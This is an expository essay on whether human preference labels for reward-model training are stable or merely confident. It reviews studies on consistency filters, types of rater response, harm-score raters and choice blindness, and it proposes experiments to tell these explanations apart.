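A judgment is stable if it holds across time, presentation order and equivalent wordings of the task. It is confident if the rater's margin is large at the moment she chooses. A model with a single fixed margin can't separate these properties, so let the margin on occasion t be

dₜ = D + eₜ,

where D is the rater's lasting preference and eₜ is a shift that lasts for one session. She might, for example, have just read several evasive answers and lost patience with caution. A confident judgment has a dₜ far from 0. A stable one has a D far from 0 and shifts that are too small to reverse it.

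Suppose one rater has a D of 2 and no shifts. Another has a D of 0, but her margin is 2 on half of all days and −2 on the others. Both choose the response they favour that day 88% of the time, and both agree with themselves on 79% of same-day repeats, so a filter that repeats pairs within a session keeps their labels at the same rate. If the pair returns on another day, the first rater still agrees with herself 79% of the time, but the second does so only 50% of the time.

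Even with a long delay, passing one check is weak evidence that a label reflects a steady preference. A rater with a steady margin of 2 passes 79% of the time, and a rater with no preference passes 50% of the time. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the rater has a steady preference from 50% to only 61%.

### Which labels pass and which fail

These examples are invented, and the percentages assume no position bias and no memory of the first choice:

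| What lies behind the label | Example | Same choice later that day | Same choice a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled preference | The rater has always disliked flattery and picks the answer that doesn't open with a compliment | 91% | 91% |
| Obvious pair | One answer gives Australia's capital as Canberra, the other as Sydney | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Fixed shortcut | The rater picks the longer answer without reading either | 100% | 100% |
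| Guess | The rater clicks at random to finish sooner | 50% | 50% |
| Near-tie | Two recipes differ only in the order of their final tips | 50% | 50% |
| Weak but real preference | The rater picks the drier of two jokes three times out of four | 63% | 63% |
| Conflict of values | One answer about a parent's illness is blunt and complete, the other gentle and vague | 79% | 50% |

Guesses that pass the filter look the same as settled preferences. Near-ties, weak preferences and value conflicts fail most often, although a same-day check would catch few of the value conflicts.

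The shortcut does best on the consistency filter, and it meets the definition of stability because no delay, swap or rewording would change the choice. But it isn't a judgment of quality. AI judges can also be consistent without judging quality well. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had the language model LLaMA-3-8B score 300 responses three times each. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of responses, but the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score. The nine human annotators agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlation.

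Labels that fail a consistency filter may reflect real ambiguity rather than mistakes. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from the variation that arises when an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure or several answers are plausible. Plank mostly discusses differences between people, but one person's labels can vary in the same way when two responses are nearly tied. Discarding these labels may be harmful. Plank cites one study in which training only on high-agreement items could make a model worse, and another in which training on ambiguous items helped a model handle unfamiliar kinds of data.

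The best evidence on people torn between values comes from decisions about kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients randomly switching sides.

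People made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Choices were less stable when people found a pair difficult or took longer over it. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to people's choices in each session. Models from different sessions made different predictions, as we would expect if people weighed the patients' features differently from day to day.

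Answers to one controversial pair split 53% to 47%. If everyone had answered at random, each person's more frequent choice would have made up about 60% of their answers. The actual figure was 86%, so most people had a definite preference, and the even split came largely from people disagreeing with each other. A filter that required agreement between people would drop this pair, while one that required each person to answer consistently would keep about 80% of its labels, judging by the mean and spread of people's stability.

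### Four response types

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels by what produced them. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but must respond. The idea goes back to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked people the same political questions months apart and found that on several issues many answers seemed almost random. A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. In a classic example from gambling experiments, people choose one option over another but give the other a higher value when asked to put a number on each.

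The other two types are measurement artifacts, where the rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read properly, and genuine preferences, which may still be weak or only partly formed. To see how often each type produced contradictions, the researchers classified 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had given the same response from the same model two different scores:

| Response type | Example, with the scores from one person | Cases | Suggested treatment |
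|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) | Exclude, or give little weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) | Ask the question better and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen raters |
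| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) | Use for training |

A consistency filter would drop all 44, although the researchers would exclude only some of them.

### What the 44 cases can and can't show

The researchers selected these cases because the scores were at least 15 points apart, so the 57% is a share of contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that they can't use it to estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings. A filter would keep those ratings, but someone with no opinion about a greeting could easily score it 50 both times.

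The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. They considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange. Their classifications closely followed the type of content. They classified as non-attitudes 25 of the 26 cases that involved pleasantries or facts, and none of the 18 that involved opinions, values or requested work.

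The researchers treat this strong association as support for their categories, but they had used content to assign those categories. The ratings alone would not have separated the two main types, since the average gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. The researchers acknowledge that both types could produce identical behaviour.

Some of the 25 non-attitudes may be careless ratings. One person scored the same accurate answer about geocaching 89 and 15, and the researchers saw no basis for a preference in it. But people do prefer accurate answers, and this person may have misread the response or misplaced the slider. When a careless score went to an obviously bad response, such as one that just repeated the user's words, the researchers called it a measurement artifact rather than a non-attitude.

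Context could also explain some of the changes, because PRISM participants score responses in sets. A plain greeting might score 100 as the best of one set and 10 as the worst of another. The participant would then have a consistent preference among greetings but no fixed idea of what a score of 50 means. A few people may also account for many of the cases, since the three scores for "Hello" alone make three contradictory pairs.

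### Consistent raters and harm scores

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts. The scale ran from 0 (illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). The researchers wanted to study disagreement, so they chose 64% of the prompts from around the middle of the intended range of harm.

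Ghafouri and colleagues used these scores to find out what removing inconsistent raters would do. Without repeated prompts, they couldn't calculate self-agreement, so they grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random.

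A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores differ as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers interpret lower ratios as evidence of more stable preferences. Most raters averaged below 1, and they did not divide into separate good and bad groups.

However, a rater with perfectly stable judgments can have a high ratio or a low one. Suppose every theme contains equal numbers of mild and severe prompts. One rater gives every mild prompt 20 and every severe prompt 80, whatever the theme, so her ratio is 1 or slightly above. Another gives every prompt about children 80 and every prompt about money 20, so her ratio is 0. Both might repeat their scores exactly a month later. The ratio measures how far a rater judges by topic, not whether she would repeat her judgments.

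Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. Another possible explanation is that some raters judge by topic. Someone who considers everything about self-harm dangerous will have a low ratio on that theme and will give high scores to even its mildest questions. Because the dataset has so many borderline prompts, this habit could produce much of the gap.

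Removing the inconsistent raters reversed 11.3% of verdicts according to the paper's appendix, not the 18.6% given in the abstract. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11, or 7.3%. The abstract seems to have added the results of these two separate filters, which together make 28 reversals, or 18.7%.

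Some of those 17 reversals would probably have happened with a random half of the raters. If the share of people who consider a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 10% to 90% across the prompts, a random half would reverse seven or eight verdicts on average. The appendix doesn't report how many verdicts a random half reversed.

### Less room at the top of the scale

Strict raters might also look consistent because the limited room near 100 will keep their scores within a theme close together. The ratio partly corrects for this by dividing by the variance of the rater's own scores, which will also be small.

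The correction isn't perfect, because the limit compresses scores for severe themes more than for mild ones. Suppose a strict rater gives three prompts about money 40, 60 and 80, and would give three about children 100, 120 and 140 if the scale allowed it. Without the limit, her ratio would be 0.29 for both themes. With the limit, all three prompts about children get 100, which lowers the ratio for that theme to 0. But her scores as a whole also vary less, which raises the ratio for money to 0.63. Her average ratio hardly changes, going from 0.29 to 0.31.

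With a different mixture of themes, the average could fall or rise more. The ceiling could therefore still cause the link between strictness and consistency, but it is a weaker explanation than it would be for raw variances. The appendices don't test this explanation, but the researchers could do so by recalculating the correlation without the themes in which a rater's scores cluster near 0 or 100.

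Even if the link is real, the stricter verdicts aren't necessarily better. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores and that more educated people gave lower ones. They treat such differences as legitimate perspectives. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits barely predicted inconsistency. A filter is therefore unlikely to remove a particular demographic group, but it could still remove a more permissive point of view.

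### Choice blindness

People who know their own preferences should notice when someone attributes the wrong one to them. Psychologists call the failure to notice this "choice blindness." In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, then were shown the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

Wu adapted this method to response comparisons. Fifty paid participants each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, shown side by side. After half of these choices, participants saw a single response on a new page, read that they had selected it as the better one, and were asked for a reason. Four times per participant, it was the response they had rejected.

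Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One person had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's association with the "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

The reasons people wrote make the 91% less striking. In 42 of the 200 cases, or 21%, the reason clearly matched the rejected response on the screen. In 69 cases it matched the response the person had actually chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either. In those 69 cases, people may have remembered why they made their choice and not read the new page closely, which would suggest that they had real reasons for it. Language models did most of this classification, and Wu recommends having people check a sample.

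Some participants may also have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response was not the one they had chosen. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end.

The website recorded each choice before the swap, so no label changed. A rater who failed to notice the wrong response on the explanation page might still pick the same response if she saw the pair again. Ordinary comparison tasks often don't have an explanation page. The 91% therefore isn't an error rate for labels, and Wu leaves test-retest stability to future work. The pairs may also have been unusually close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

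The experiment casts doubt on checks that ask raters to confirm or explain an earlier choice. When raters didn't notice that the responses had been swapped, their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a developer could not easily pick them out. Asking raters to choose again between the two responses is a better check.

A false record of a rater's choice could lead her to choose consistently with it later. Wu cites an earlier study in which people who had accepted a swapped face as their choice tended to favour that face in later choices. If raters behave the same way, someone who is shown the wrong response as her choice because of a software error might pick it when the pair returns.

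### Noise, weak preferences and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections to their account. One is that developers only need a better statistical model of noise. Chew and colleagues show how such a model might begin, by giving each rater a personal true value for each item:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

where μⱼ is the value that raters share for item j and δᵢⱼ is how far rater i's own interpretation departs from it. The model then adds separate terms for how reliably the rater expresses that interpretation. Someone who always finds sarcasm toxic has a large δᵢⱼ for sarcastic comments, while someone who marks them differently each time is unreliable.

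This objection works well when raters who have no preference choose at random. Their labels for a pair of greetings, for example, will split evenly, and the reward model will correctly learn a score gap of 0. The objection is weaker when these raters follow a cue. If they all pick the longer greeting, the reward model learns that length is valuable. A noise model can correct for a cue only if developers know about it and have data in which it varies independently of quality. With one label per rater and pair, the noise model also can't separate a lasting interpretation from a passing mood.

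Ghafouri and colleagues add that different response types need different remedies. For example, estimating more noise for a confusing question doesn't make the question clearer. They also argue that ordinary noise models can't easily handle errors that lean toward permissive judgments, but this argument is less convincing because it relies on their inconsistency ratio.

Another objection is that variable choices can still express a preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept for someone who picks A over B 75% of the time. That tendency may be stable even though individual labels vary. A filter that keeps only pairs whose two labels match would drop 37.5% of this person's pairs, and 90% of the remaining labels would favour A, which overstates the preference.

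The kidney experiments suggest that inattention, a simpler explanation for inconsistency, can't account for all of it. Boerstler and colleagues discarded any session in which a person failed an attention check. In the larger study, people also had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the uncontroversial pairs, people departed from their usual choice no more than 1% of the time. If they were equally inattentive on the controversial pairs, inattention would account for about 1 of the 12 to 14 percentage points by which their choices varied.

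They didn't seem to rush the controversial pairs either, which took them nine or ten seconds on average, versus about eight for the others. But each patient had only five short features. A rater comparing two long essays has many more chances to skip something, so inattention could explain a larger share of contradictions in preference data than it did here.

### Tests that could separate the readings

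If the labels that survive a consistency filter are only confident ones, the strength of a rater's initial preference should predict how often she repeats a choice, whatever the subject. To test this, researchers could record how strongly she says she prefers the chosen response and how long she takes to choose, then match pairs about facts with pairs about tone on both measures. If she repeats 85% of the choices about facts a month later but only 65% of those about tone, confidence isn't the whole explanation. Stated strength is a rough guide to actual strength, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people failed to repeat about a quarter of the choices in which they had rated one response "much better".

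A third judgment, which the filter doesn't use, would test the survivors directly. Let A be self-agreement on the first two showings. If a rater's probability of choosing each response stays the same and she judges every showing independently, the third choice should match a surviving label with probability

(3A − 1) / (2A).

This works for any mixture of easy and hard pairs. If p is the probability of choosing response 1 in a given pair, two choices match with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p) and three match with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Across all pairs, both match rates depend only on the average of p(1 − p), so A is enough to predict how often a third choice matches the first two.

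For the two raters at the start of this section, A is 0.79 when the first two showings are on the same day, which predicts that a third showing will match 87% of the surviving labels. If the third showing is on another day, the rater with the steady margin would still match 87%, but the rater whose preference depends on the day would match only 50%.

Memory could also cause a shortfall. Suppose a rater makes her usual choice 80% of the time, but remembers and repeats 30% of her first choices at the second showing. For pairs where her first two choices agree, the formula would predict a matching third choice 86% of the time. The actual rate would be 73% if she had forgotten her earlier choices by the third showing. Asking which pairs she remembers would help here too.

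Three judgments per pair still can't show whether a rater is fairly sure about every pair or certain about some and guessing on the rest. If she judged each pair four times with self-agreement of 68%, she would make the same choice every time on 41% of pairs if she were fairly sure about all of them, and on 44% if she were certain about 36% and guessed on the others. Detecting such a small difference would take about 2,300 pairs with four judgments each.

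Asking raters again after longer delays would show why their choices change. If choices vary only at random, self-agreement should be the same after a day, a week and three months. If moods or recent tasks shift the margin, self-agreement should fall between the first session and the next and then level off. If people's opinions are changing, self-agreement should keep falling. Boerstler and colleagues' design, with two showings in each of up to ten sessions, allows the first part of this comparison within a single study.

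Researchers could also reword the task. A rater could first choose the answer she would "rather receive" and later the one she "likes better", while a control group sees the same wording twice. Any extra changes in the first group's choices would come from the wording. In a similar survey, Ghafouri and colleagues had 15 people score two pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings. The average harm score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. The new wording must ask for the same thing, because a rater who chooses one answer as more informative and the other as more comforting hasn't contradicted herself.

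Reflection might help people who are torn between values. Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. To test this, researchers could have half the raters write down what matters to them in an answer while the others wait for the same length of time. If writing helps people form a preference, the raters who wrote should choose more consistently between a blunt answer and a gentle one a month later, but not between two nearly identical recipes. If their recipe choices also became more consistent, they would probably be following a rule they had written down, such as picking the shorter answer, even where they had no preference.
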